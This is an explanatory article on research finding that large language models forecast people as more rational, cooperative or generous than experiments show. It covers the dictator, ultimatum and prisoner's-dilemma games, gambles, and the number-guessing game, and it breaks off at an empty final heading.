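# Language models that predict people to be more rational and more generous than they are

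## The experiments, the human results and the ways a model is asked about people

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of human writing, and researchers have begun to use them in place of human participants. Some researchers ask a model to predict what people will choose in an experiment, while others have the model take part as if it were a person. Both uses save time and money, but they depend on the model accurately representing how people behave.

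Language models' predictions about people are often too flattering. In the dictator game, one person receives money and decides how much, if any, to give to another, who has no say. People give away about 28% on average. Researchers showed OpenAI's GPT-4 the instructions from past dictator experiments and asked it to forecast the results. It predicted fewer selfish choices and more wholly altruistic ones than the participants had made. This is a case of idealization, an error in which a model describes people as closer to an ideal of rationality or goodness than their recorded behaviour shows. The questions are how far the error extends and whether it comes from the text that models learn from, the later training that turns them into agreeable assistants, or both. The answers also affect how far to trust a model's description of itself.

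### Four games and how people play them

Economists treat the dictator game as a fairly pure measure of generosity because the recipient cannot retaliate. The 28% average comes from *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011), which pooled 616 versions of the experiment from 131 papers. In *Altruism by age and social proximity*, Long and Krause (2017) cite that average and got nearly the same result, 27.7%, when they asked 496 Americans to divide ten hypothetical lottery tickets with someone else. The match is probably partly luck, because their recipients ranged from close family to strangers. They also cite an earlier summary of individual behaviour, in which about a fifth of dictators give nothing, most of the others give up to half, and very few give more. Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed Engel's data in 2014 and found the results sound with one exception. Giving drops in versions that also let the dictator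 take money from the other player, so the 28% is a poor benchmark for those.

The ultimatum game adds a right of refusal to the dictator game. One player proposes a division, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, and a proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount possible. In experiments, people usually offer more than that, and responders refuse some positive offers. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers, all with real money at stake, and found an average offer of 40.4% and a refusal rate of 16.2%. Average offers in single studies ranged from 26% among participants in Peru to 51% in a small Japanese group. These offers reflect fear of refusal as well as generosity. The 12-point gap between average ultimatum offers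 and dictator gifts is a rough estimate of how much that fear adds, though the two averages come from different sets of experiments.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) had 348 participants in California each play the game once. If both players defected, each got $2. If only one defected, the defector got $7 and the cooperator got $1. If both cooperated, each got $3, $4, $5 or $6, depending on the session. Defecting paid more whatever the other player did, but 23% of participants cooperated when mutual cooperation paid $3 each, 34% when it paid $4, 51% when it paid $5 and 60% when it paid $6.

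Later comparisons with models often need a single range for human cooperation in this game. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) uses 20 to 50% for the SILICA benchmark and attributes this range to *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018), a meta-study of 96 experiments with more than 3,500 participants. The range is only a rough guide, because the top rate in California lies outside it and cooperation depends on the type of participant as well as the payoffs. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that students in Nottingham cooperated 28 to 49% of the time, depending on the game, while workers on Amazon's online job platform cooperated 40 to 60% of the time in the same eight games. A forecast of 60% could therefore be right for the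 online workers but far too high for the students.

The public goods game involves the same conflict in a group. In a common version, four players each receive 20 points a round and put as many as they like into a shared pot, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally. A player gets back only 0.4 of each point they contribute, so they lose 0.6 of a point while the group as a whole gains 0.6. Burton-Chellew and West collected 237 such games with 17,940 participants in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*. Contributions started at 49% of what players had and fell by 2.4 percentage points a round.

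At that pace, a ten-round game would end near 27%. Bin Tareaf uses 15% as the human value for the tenth round. The decline is steeper in some designs, such as those with small groups, and the final value is much less well established than the starting value.

Burton-Chellew and West also dispute what the early contributions mean. They argue that many players are confused at first and learn from their own payoffs to keep more. They point to ten games in which contributing everything was best for both the individual and the group. Players began by contributing about 66%, although selfish and generous players alike should have contributed everything. Other researchers put the share of confused players at only 4 to 10%, so the dispute is unresolved. This matters when comparing models with people, because a model that contributes half out of a leaning towards sharing might match the human figure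 even if people contribute that much out of confusion.

### Standards of rationality and standards of fairness

All the figures so far are descriptive, meaning they concern how people act. The experiments with language models use several normative standards, which concern how people should act, and these standards conflict.

The usual standard of rationality for a gamble is expected value, the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A 40% chance of $100 has an expected value of $40, so by this standard it beats a certain $30. Many sensible people would take the $30 because they dislike risk. More elaborate theories of rational choice allow for that, but the choice still departs from expected value.

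For games, the standard is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. If players want only money, the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is for both to defect. The ultimatum game has many equilibria. For example, if the responder would refuse anything below half, the proposer's best reply is to offer half. Predicting a tiny offer requires the further assumption that the responder will not carry out a refusal that costs them money.

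Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, describe the fairness norm in the dictator game as an equal split. They model a person's satisfaction as the money they keep minus a penalty that grows with the square of how far they fall short of the norm. For a dictator who gives away a share *c* of the sum, this is (1 − *c*) − γ(0.5 − *c*)², where γ measures how much the person minds breaking the norm. The best choice is then to give nothing if γ is 1 or less, 25% if γ is 2, and 40% if γ is 5.

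Every one of these dictators is rational in the sense that they do the best they can by their own preferences. Game theory does not require anyone to be selfish. So a paper that reports that a model expects people to be "too rational" needs to specify the standard of rationality, which in these games is nearly always maximizing one's own money.

| Game | Self-interested choice | Fair or cooperative choice | What people do |
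|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Give nothing | Give half | Give about 28% |
| Ultimatum | Offer the minimum; accept anything | Offer half; refuse unfair offers | Offer about 40%; refuse about 16% of offers |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate roughly 20–50% of the time |
| Public goods | Contribute nothing | Contribute everything | Start near half, then decline |

People's average behaviour falls between the two ideals in every row, so a model can err in either direction, but not in both at once on the same quantity. A forecast of average dictator giving is too generous if it is above 28% and too rational if it is below. One model can make both errors only in different tasks, for example by predicting that people choose gambles by expected value and also split money evenly, or when the critics apply different standards. It could also make both within the ultimatum game,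 which has two roles, by predicting that proposers offer half and responders accept every offer.

Norms are also facts about a population, and researchers can measure them. Niszczota and Antoniou showed British participants eleven ways of splitting £10 and paid them for correctly guessing how most others would rate each split. A model that says people give half in a dictator game is idealizing them, because "half" better describes what people consider proper than what they give.

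### Forecasting, simulating and playing as itself

A researcher can put any of these games to a model in three ways. In forecasting, the researcher asks the model to predict one person's choice or the share of a population that will make each choice. In simulating, the researcher asks the model to choose as if it were a human participant, often one with a stated age, job and country. When the model plays as itself, the researcher describes the game and asks for a decision, without asking the model to act as a human or predict one.

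Even for people, predicting what others will do is a different task from choosing what to do. Charness and colleagues asked participants who had just played the prisoner's dilemma to guess how many others had cooperated. Cooperators' average guesses ranged from 47 to 68% across the four payoffs, and defectors' from 28 to 43%. People's choices are clearly correlated with their beliefs about others, though the experiment doesn't show which causes which. Making a prediction may also change the choice. Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, pooled 27 studies and found lower contributions where experimenters had asked players beforehand what they expected of others.

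Results from models call for further caution because a forecast can describe a mixture of choices, such as a fifth of people giving nothing and a third giving half, while each simulated participant must make a single choice. If the model picks the most likely choice every time, a hundred simulated dictators may all give half, even though the same model would forecast the mixture correctly. The error would then come from the sampling, not from what the model has learned about people.

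When a model plays a game as itself, its choices are even further from a prediction about people. A model that gives away half its money isn't predicting what anyone else would do, so its choice can't be wrong about people. It also gains nothing by keeping the money. And it isn't obvious that a model should follow human norms. Niszczota and Antoniou found that people rate divisions of money as less appropriate when a language model makes them on someone's behalf than when a person does. Generous play can suggest why a model predicts that people will be generous, but a study has to test that prediction separately.

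### Base models and what later training adds

A base model is trained only to predict the next piece of text. For each passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation slightly more likely. Over trillions of repetitions, the model learns a great deal about people from what they write. This text includes etiquette guides, novels, economics textbooks and reports of real experiments, and much of it describes how people ought to behave or how they like to see themselves. A base model's predictions could therefore idealize people even before anyone trains it to be helpful. Base models are also convenient for research because their probabilities for "cooperate" and "defect" can serve directly as a forecast of the share of people who choose each.

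Post-training turns a base model into one that people can talk to. Developers usually start by training the model to imitate examples of good answers to requests, and many now also train it on problems with checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics and programming. The result is a post-trained model, which some papers call "aligned". Nearly every model the public uses is post-trained. A base model will continue a text in the voice of a miser or a saint, depending on how the text begins, while a post-trained model answers by default as one consistent character, a polite and well-informed assistant.

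Preference training is the part of post-training that rewards the answers judges prefer. In the classic version, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model learns to give scores that match those picks, and the developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly. In newer versions, an AI system often does the judging. A judge comparing two forecasts of a dictator game seldom has the experimental data and may well favour the forecast that sounds kinder or more reasonable, so preference training could plausibly lead models to idealize people. Researchers can test this by giving the same forecasting task to one model before and after the training. Comparing two unrelated models would mix the effect of the training with every other difference between them.

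### Average error and correlation

How well a model seems to predict people depends heavily on the measure used. If people cooperate at rates of 20, 40 and 60% in three games and a model forecasts 50, 70 and 90%, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though every forecast is 30 points too high. Correlation measures whether the forecasts rise and fall in step with the actual rates, so it stays the same if every forecast is raised by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number.

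The average signed error, which is the forecast minus the actual result, is more useful for measuring idealization. A positive value for cooperation means that the model predicts more cooperation than people show on average. Many studies instead report the average absolute error. Misses in opposite directions don't cancel out in this average, so it shows the size of the typical miss, but not whether the model predicts too much or too little.

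Charness and colleagues paid 199 people who had not played to guess the cooperation rates in their four prisoner's dilemmas. The average guesses were 46, 53, 56 and 63%, against true rates of 23, 34, 51 and 60%. These averages were in the right order and had a correlation of about 0.97 with the true rates, but all four were too high, by 13 points on average and by 23 in the game where people cooperated least. People who had just played guessed more accurately. Their guesses were too high in two games and too low in the other two, with a signed error of about 3 points and an absolute error of about 6.

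So people, too, can expect more cooperation from others than actually occurs, at least in this game and when they have not faced the choice themselves. A model that overestimates cooperation by 13 points here would do no worse than these people did. Few studies of language models include human forecasters, so it is hard to say how much of a model's error is specific to models.

A model can predict the average correctly and still be wrong about how people choose. A forecast that every dictator gives exactly 28% would match the average but miss both the people who keep everything and the people who split the money evenly. Detecting that error requires comparing the whole spread of choices, including, for example, the share of people who give nothing.

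## Forecasting choices between gambles

Gambles are convenient for testing whether models predict people to be too rational. Expected value favours one option in almost every problem, and the forecaster doesn't have to guess what another player is thinking, as in number-guessing games. Researchers have also recorded how people choose in thousands of gambles. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared such a record with the forecasts of five models from 2024: Meta's Llama 3 in a small and a large version, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. When the OpenAI models wrote out their reasoning first, they predicted that people would nearly always pick the gamble with the higher expected value, but people pick it much less often.

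### The choices13k problems

The human data come from choices13k, a dataset that Joshua Peterson, one of the paper's authors, published with other colleagues in 2021. It contains 13,006 problems, and in each one at least 15 people chose between two gambles. Each person made the choice five times, and the dataset gives the share of answers that went to each gamble. Liu and colleagues kept the 9,831 problems in which participants could see all the probabilities and got feedback on the outcomes.

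Suppose one gamble pays $4 for certain and the other pays $10 half the time and nothing otherwise. The risky gamble has an expected value of $5, so a forecaster who thinks everyone goes by expected value predicts that 100% of people will take it. If only 45% do, the forecast is off by 0.55. Liu and colleagues averaged the squared error over all the problems, and for this one it would be 0.55², or about 0.30. A forecast of 50% would have had a squared error of 0.0025.

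Liu and colleagues asked the models which gamble a person would choose, what percentage of a group would choose each gamble, and which gamble "you" would choose. They describe the last question as simulating a participant, but the prompt doesn't tell the model to act as a human, so this is closer to the model answering as itself. They had Claude 3 Opus forecast only individual choices because of the cost.

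Each task came in two versions. One asked the model for only the answer, and the other asked it to reason step by step in writing first, which is known as chain-of-thought prompting. In a trial on 1,000 problems, models that wrote out their reasoning gave the same answer each time they were given the same problem, so the researchers collected only one answer per problem in this version. Its forecasts of individual choice are therefore always 0% or 100%.

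### What written reasoning does to the forecasts

The table shows the results for forecasts of individual choices. For comparison, human choices have a correlation of 0.48 with the expected-value rule.

| Model | With expected value, answer only | With expected value, after reasoning | With human choices, answer only | With human choices, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (small) | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
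| Llama 3 (large) | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.76 | not tested | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

After reasoning, all five models made predictions that followed expected value more closely than people's choices do, four of them by a wide margin. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.94 means that it predicted people would choose the gamble with the higher expected value in about 97% of the problems. The published figures for people imply that the majority chose that gamble in only about 74%.

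Written reasoning raised the correlation between forecasts and human choices for all four models tested with and without it, so it helped them identify the more popular gamble. But it also raised the average squared error for three of the four. The large Llama 3's error rose from 0.11 to 0.16. Without reasoning, its answers varied between attempts and averaged out to shares such as 70%, while with reasoning every forecast was 0% or 100%. GPT-4o's error fell from 0.20 to 0.16, but it gave only one answer per problem both with and without reasoning.

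These errors are large. The paper's correlations and errors together imply that human shares have a standard deviation of a little over 0.2. Forecasting 50% for every problem would therefore give an average squared error of about 0.05, less than a third of GPT-4o's, although it would be useless for telling which gamble is more popular.

The all-or-nothing answers explain only part of this. Liu and colleagues also asked for percentages, which allowed GPT-4o to predict a 55–45 split. Its error fell to 0.13, but its forecasts still had a correlation of 0.85 with expected value and only 0.58 with human choices. When they asked GPT-4o what "you" would choose, its answers had a correlation of 0.93 with expected value. So the model's predictions about other people were much like its own choices.

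Without written reasoning, the models' predictions didn't closely match either people's choices or expected value. The researchers fitted 18 theories of human choice to GPT-4 Turbo's answers in these cases. The best fit was a mixture of two ways of treating probability. Most of the time, the model gave probabilities roughly their proper weight, but in a minority of cases it ignored them and weighted every outcome equally. Equal weighting mispredicts people, but not by idealizing them. It treats a 5% chance of $100 as an even chance of $100 or nothing, which makes the gamble look much better than a certain $20.

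### Monkeys, and other clues in the prompt

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models assume people are more rational than they are. The models may instead work out which gamble is better and give that as their answer, with little regard for who is choosing.

The researchers repeated the forecasts with GPT-4o for women and men in three age groups, and then for a monkey. For the six groups of people, the forecasts made after reasoning had correlations of 0.96 to 0.97 with expected value and 0.53 to 0.55 with actual human choices. The forecasts for the monkey had a lower correlation with expected value, 0.87, but matched human choices better, with a correlation of 0.63.

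So the forecast depends partly on who is choosing, though age and sex made almost no difference. GPT-4o can predict less rational choices when the prompt suggests them. But a correlation of 0.87 is still very high for a monkey, which suggests that much of the forecast comes from the arithmetic, regardless of who is choosing. The result also doesn't show that GPT-4o captures how people depart from expected value. Predicting some cruder choices may have been enough to bring its forecasts closer to people's choices.

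The wording of the prompts probably contributed too. Every version includes the phrase "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which might also lead a person to predict that the chooser would take the gamble with the higher expected value. Liu and colleagues adapted the wording from earlier work and did not test a version without that phrase, so it is unclear how much of the result depends on it. The prompts also omit that participants made each choice five times and saw feedback, so the models were forecasting a slightly different experiment.

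The payment rule also complicates the comparison. According to the prompts, participants received 10% of their winnings as a bonus, and a loss counted as zero. Suppose the options are $4 for certain and an even chance of winning or losing $20. The gamble has an expected value of zero, so the $4 is the better choice by expected value, and it brings a bonus of 40 cents. But because a loss counts as zero, the gamble brings an average bonus of $1. Some human choices that look irrational in this comparison may have been sensible ways to earn money. This affects only problems with possible losses and doesn't make GPT-4o's forecasts any more accurate, but it weakens the claim that every departure from expected value is irrational.

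### Inferring what people like from what they choose

In the second experiment, the model instead sees what someone chose and has to judge what that person likes. The task comes from *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017). In that study, 85 students saw cards showing 47 choices that other people had supposedly made between bags of candy or, for about half the students, between sets of electric shocks. The chosen option always included an item X. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X or, for shocks, could tolerate it. For example, choosing X alone over a bag of four different candies is strong evidence that the person likes X, while choosing X and three other candies over a single candy is very weak evidence.

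Jern and colleagues compared these rankings with a mathematical model in two steps. The first step is a rule for how people choose, based on the work of the psychologist Duncan Luce. Each item has a utility, a number for how much the person likes it, and the utility *U* of a bag is the sum for its contents. The probability of choosing bag *j* is

P(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*U*ₖ),

where the sum runs over all the bags on offer. Better bags are more likely choices, but none is certain.

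The second step uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the choice to the utilities:

P(utilities | choice) = P(choice | utilities) × P(utilities) / P(choice).

In one example, someone chooses a bag containing only candy X over two others, one with candy A and one with candy B. Each candy is worth either 1 or 2 to this person, and before seeing the choice, an observer gives each candy a 40% chance of being worth 2.

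If X is worth 2 and A and B are each worth 1, Luce's rule gives a probability of e² / (e² + e + e), or about 58%, that the person picks X. If A and B are also worth 2, the probability is a third. Averaged over all the possible values of A and B, a person who values X at 2 picks it 46.3% of the time. A person whose tastes are unknown picks it 33.3% of the time, because nothing distinguishes the three candies in advance. By Bayes' rule, seeing the choice raises the probability that this person values X at 2 from 40% to 0.40 × 0.463 / 0.333, or about 56%. The probability would have risen to 51% if only one bag had been left behind, and would have stayed at 40% if every bag had contained X.

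Ranking all 47 choices by the average utility inferred for X gave a correlation of 0.98 with the students' ranking for candies and 0.90 for shocks. Liu and colleagues then gave the task to their five language models. GPT-4 Turbo could not produce a valid ranking of all 47 choices at once, so they had the models compare all 1,081 possible pairs and ranked the choices by how many comparisons each won. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing before answering, its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's for candies and 0.87 for shocks. Without written reasoning, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.51.

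GPT-4o predicted people's choices poorly but closely matched the conclusions people draw from other people's choices. Liu and colleagues explain both results by proposing that the models expect people to act rationally, as people themselves expect of others. This shared expectation could also explain why a chatbot's rational behaviour seems natural to its users even when people would behave differently.

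But "rational" means something much weaker in the candy task. The task involves no probabilities, and the observer needs to assume only that people tend to choose what they like, which is usually true. An observer could assume this and still know that many people turn down a gamble with a higher expected value.

Jern and colleagues also found that people do not expect others to choose perfectly. In another experiment, 30 participants compared pairs of choices that would be equally informative if everyone always took the best option. For example, a perfect chooser would always repeat a choice, so seeing it again would add no information. But participants treated the repeated choice as stronger evidence of a preference, which makes sense only if people sometimes don't choose the best option.

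The high correlation also doesn't show exactly how rational the imagined chooser is. When Jern and colleagues replaced Luce's rule with one in which the probability of a choice rises in proportion to its utility, the correlation with people's candy rankings was still 0.96. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.97 is good evidence that it interprets choices much as people do, but weak evidence that people would make the same mistakes about gambles.

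### How people forecast other people's gambles

The direct test would be to ask people to forecast the choices in choices13k. Liu and colleagues list the lack of such a test among the limitations of their study. Earlier research suggests that people would make some errors in the same direction.

People's choices between gambles typically follow a fourfold pattern. They take risks for a small chance of a large gain but prefer safety when the chance of a gain is moderate or high. They avoid a small chance of a large loss but gamble when a loss is likely. Faro and Rottenstreich (2006), in *Affect, Empathy, and Regressive Mispredictions of Others' Preferences Under Risk*, found in four studies that people expect others to follow this pattern but substantially underestimate how strongly others avoid or seek risk. Their predictions are closer to risk neutrality, which means caring only about expected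 value, than the actual choices are.

Faro and Rottenstreich attribute this partly to emotion. The prospect of winning or losing stirs feelings in the person choosing, and a forecaster who feels them less strongly underestimates their influence. *Why Can't We Accurately Predict Others' Decisions?* cites later support for this account, including brain-imaging studies in which the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, was less active when people predicted others' decisions than when they made their own.

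The human evidence isn't entirely consistent. Hsee and Weber (1997) found in three experiments that people predicted others to be more risk-seeking than themselves, for losses as well as gains. This fits a shift towards risk neutrality for gains, where people usually play safe, but contradicts one for losses, where they already tend to take risks. The error persisted when people were paid for accurate predictions, but vanished when the other person was vivid rather than abstract. The prompts for the language models refer to the chooser as "a person", which is very abstract.

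Asking people to forecast the same gambles from the same prompts would help to separate two explanations of GPT-4o's error. If their forecasts were nearly as close to expected value as GPT-4o's, the model would be repeating a common human misjudgement, which it could have learned from human writing. If their forecasts were much closer to the actual choices, most of the error would need another explanation, such as the model's training in calculation. Some of the forecasters should write out their reasoning first, since the models come so close to expected value when they do the same. Otherwise the comparison would confuse a difference between people and models with the effect of calculating before answering.

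The existing studies suggest that people would also overestimate how rational others are, but probably by less than language models do. Faro and Rottenstreich's forecasters expected others to depart from expected value in the situations where they actually did, whereas GPT-4o predicted that people would choose the gamble with the higher expected value in 97% of problems. This is only a guess, because the studies used different gambles and measures.

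### Newer models

Since Liu and colleagues' experiments, developers have trained many models to reason at length before they answer, without a special prompt. Most of the newer evidence on gambles concerns what these models choose for themselves. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered models choices such as $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, switched almost completely from the certain amount to the gamble as soon as the gamble's expected value was higher. It also weighted probabilities close to their stated values and showed little of the usual human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

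Qwen3-4B was not rational in every respect. It strongly avoided gambles with unknown probabilities, as people do, although their expected value was no reason to avoid them in these tests. It also set lower selling prices than buying prices for the same objects, whereas people typically ask for more to give up something they own. A model can therefore depart from rationality without resembling people.

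Larger models also tend to choose the option with the higher expected value. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 took a gamble over a guaranteed amount 99% of the time when the gamble's expected value was higher and 3% of the time when it was lower. The figures were 97% and 6% for Gemini 3 Flash, and 84% and 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, was much less sensitive to the difference, at 83% and 54%.

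Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people on variations of three pairs of gambles. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all built to reason before answering, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an imaginary player who always maximizes expected value. People's choices correlated at 0.14 with that player's, probably because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend not to maximize expected value. For models meant mainly for conversation, the correlation was below 0.5. But no leading model of either type had a correlation above 0.42 with human choices.

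Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that the main difference is training in mathematical reasoning. Ge and colleagues found no consistent effect of preference training, though studies of lotteries that compare base and post-trained models test this more directly. Asking the models for a one-sentence explanation moved most of them closer to expected value, but asking for a longer mathematical one often moved them part of the way back.

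Models' choices also depend on how a gamble is presented. When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes, all the leading models chose more like people and less like the maximizer. This fits the idea that models follow expected value most closely when they are given numbers they can multiply directly.

None of these three studies asked the models to predict people's choices. GPT-4o's forecasts in 2024 were similar to its own choices, so it's plausible that newer models also forecast too much rationality, but a model that reasons better might also be better at distinguishing what people would choose from what it would choose itself. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) did ask for forecasts, though from older models. It gave GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, the age, gender, education and income of real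 participants, and asked them to predict each person's choices between lotteries. Both models were less accurate when prompted in Chinese than in English, even though Chinese was closer to the participants' everyday language. Since the arithmetic is the same in both languages, the forecasts must also depend on something else.

Another way to separate calculation from beliefs about people is to remove the numbers. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025) used 1,000 choices between lotteries described only in words. For example, one option might be described as consistent but without surprisingly high rewards, and the other as suited to people who enjoy the chance of a larger gain. About 31 people made each choice, for real money. Nobody can compute an expected value from such descriptions, so almost any choice could be rational.

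Marantz and Plonsky had a language model choose between the lotteries as if it were a participant, and used a statistical model to convert its answers into predicted shares. On 100 problems held back for testing, these predictions identified the more popular option 87% of the time, with an average squared error of 0.017. After further training on human choices, GPT-4o had a somewhat lower error of 0.011 to 0.012. Further training also worked for gambles with numbers. On a part of choices13k that Liu and colleagues had left out because participants got no feedback, GPT-4o's error was 0.010 after training on about 900 problems, only slightly worse than the 0.009 of a specialized system built on psychological theory.

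GPT-4o can therefore learn to predict people's choices between gambles quite accurately, even though it doesn't when simply asked. The good result for untrained models on verbal lotteries is harder to interpret, because the statistical model had learned from human choices and could have corrected answers that were consistently too extreme. The language models' answers clearly carry information about which descriptions people prefer, but it is unknown whether they would exaggerate those preferences without the statistical model.

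## Guessing the number that other players will guess

GPT-4o predicted that people choosing between gambles would follow expected value far more often than they do, but the error had no consequences for the model. In the number-guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to a set fraction of the average wins. Winning requires correctly judging how far other people will reason, so a player who overestimates them loses. Economists call the game a beauty contest, after John Maynard Keynes's example of newspaper readers who try to pick the faces that other readers will find most attractive.

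### Levels of reasoning

Suppose the fraction is one half. People who pick at random will average 50, so a player who expects random picks should guess 25. A player who expects everyone else to guess 25 should guess 12.5, and further steps give 6.25 and about 3. Researchers call the random player level 0, the player who guesses 25 level 1, and so on. The guess at level *k* is 50 × (1/2)ᵏ, which shrinks towards 0 as *k* increases. Everyone guessing 0 is the Nash equilibrium, because half the average is then also 0.

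Most people stop after a step or two of reasoning. In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment, undergraduates guessed about 27 on average, so the winning number was about 13.5. A level-2 player would have come very close. A player who expected the others to average 6 would have guessed 3 and lost to anyone who guessed between 4 and 23. Guessing 0 would have been even worse. The best guess is therefore about one step ahead of the average player, and a player who assumes very sophisticated opponents guesses too low.

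### Five models in sixteen experiments

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, had five models play 16 versions of the game that people had played in five earlier studies. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and collected 50 answers from each model for each version. The prompt included the rules and a short description of the opponents, such as "undergraduate students" or people with low scores on a cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people check their first intuition. It also included a statement that the model belonged to the same group as its opponents and had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence.

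The table shows the four 18-player versions for which the human average is known. The winning number is the fraction multiplied by that average.

| Group and fraction | People's average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Undergraduates, 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
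| First-year economics students, 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference audience, 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

The models' average guess was below the human average in 18 of the 20 cases. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models tend to see their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do. HSE University's press release about the study, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, adds that the models often play "too smart" and lose.

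But a model that guesses below the human average may still have predicted people correctly, because the winning number is also below that average. Compared with the winning number, the models guessed too low in 11 cases and too high in nine. Claude Sonnet 4 guessed less than a point too low against Nagel's undergraduates when the fraction was one half. GPT-4o's guess of 20.4 in that game would be right if people averaged about 41, so if anything it expected people to reason less than they did. Only Llama 4 Maverick guessed too low every time. Its guess of 2 would be right if people averaged 4.

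The prompt makes it reasonable to compare the models' answers with either students' guesses or the winning number. Nearly all the answers were too sophisticated for a model simulating a student, but the results are mixed for a model trying to beat students. The researchers didn't enter the guesses in games against people, so there is no record of the models losing. *BehaviorBench* (2026) could test this, because it has models play against recorded human guesses from the teaching platform MobLab.

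Larger models also guessed lower. When the target was two thirds of the average guess, three small Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) averaged 39 to 53 against Nagel's undergraduates. The 70-billion-parameter version averaged 34, close to the students' average of 37, and the 405-billion-parameter version averaged 18. A small model can therefore come close to the human average by reasoning very little.

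### Adjusting to weaker opponents

All five models guessed higher when the prompt described weaker opponents. With a fraction of two thirds, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 8.5 in a group with high reflection scores and 27.9 in a group with low ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average rose from 0.4 to 24.9, but GPT-4o mini's rose only from 19.4 to 23.9. People adjust in the same direction. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) cites an experiment in which participants chose lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates.

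The models often adjusted by the wrong amount. The first-year students in the table guessed 10 points higher on average than the conference audience, so the winning numbers differ by about 7. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o raised their guesses by 5 to 6 points for the students, GPT-4o mini by 2, and Gemini and Llama by 15 to 16. Gemini and Llama seem to have exaggerated the difference between novices and experts.

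Descriptions of the players' moods had odd effects on the models' guesses. In three-player games with a fraction of 0.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash's guesses averaged 0.04 for a group feeling neither anger nor sadness, 5 for an angry group and 14 for a sad one. Llama 4 Maverick also guessed almost exactly 0 for the neutral group. In the original experiment, anger made people play worse but sadness had no clear effect, yet four of the five models guessed higher for the sad group than for the neutral one. Gemini and Llama seem to predict that people will reason perfectly unless the prompt gives a reason to expect otherwise.

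### The two-player game

With only two players, the lower guess always wins. If the guesses are *a* and *b*, with *a* lower, two thirds of the average is (*a* + *b*)/3. This is below the midpoint between the guesses, (*a* + *b*)/2, so it is closer to *a*. A player who guesses 0 can therefore tie but never lose, and doesn't need to predict the opponent's guess.

None of the 500 answers that Alekseenko and colleagues collected from five models for the two-player game included the argument that 0 is safe against any guess, according to GPT-4o, which they used to classify the explanations. Against first-year students, the models' average guesses ranged from 19 to 26. In one answer, GPT-4o mini supposed that the opponent might choose about 50, worked down to 33 and settled on 22, as if it were playing against a crowd. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.9 in the version with a conference audience, but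 its explanations didn't include this argument either.

These models took more steps of reasoning than the average person but missed a short proof that would have made those steps unnecessary, so they were not simply too rational. Most people miss the proof too. In the original experiment, only 10% of the students and 37% of the conference audience chose 0. The prompt may also have limited the models' reasoning by telling them to reason like first-year students, but that can't explain why they missed the proof when playing as conference attendees.

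Kader and Lee (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, found that o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, played the two-player game almost exactly as a fully rational player would, but the two other reasoning models they tested, from Anthropic and Google, did not. Even o1-preview's low guesses don't show that it found the proof, since 0 is also the equilibrium with any number of players.

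### Belief or a remembered answer

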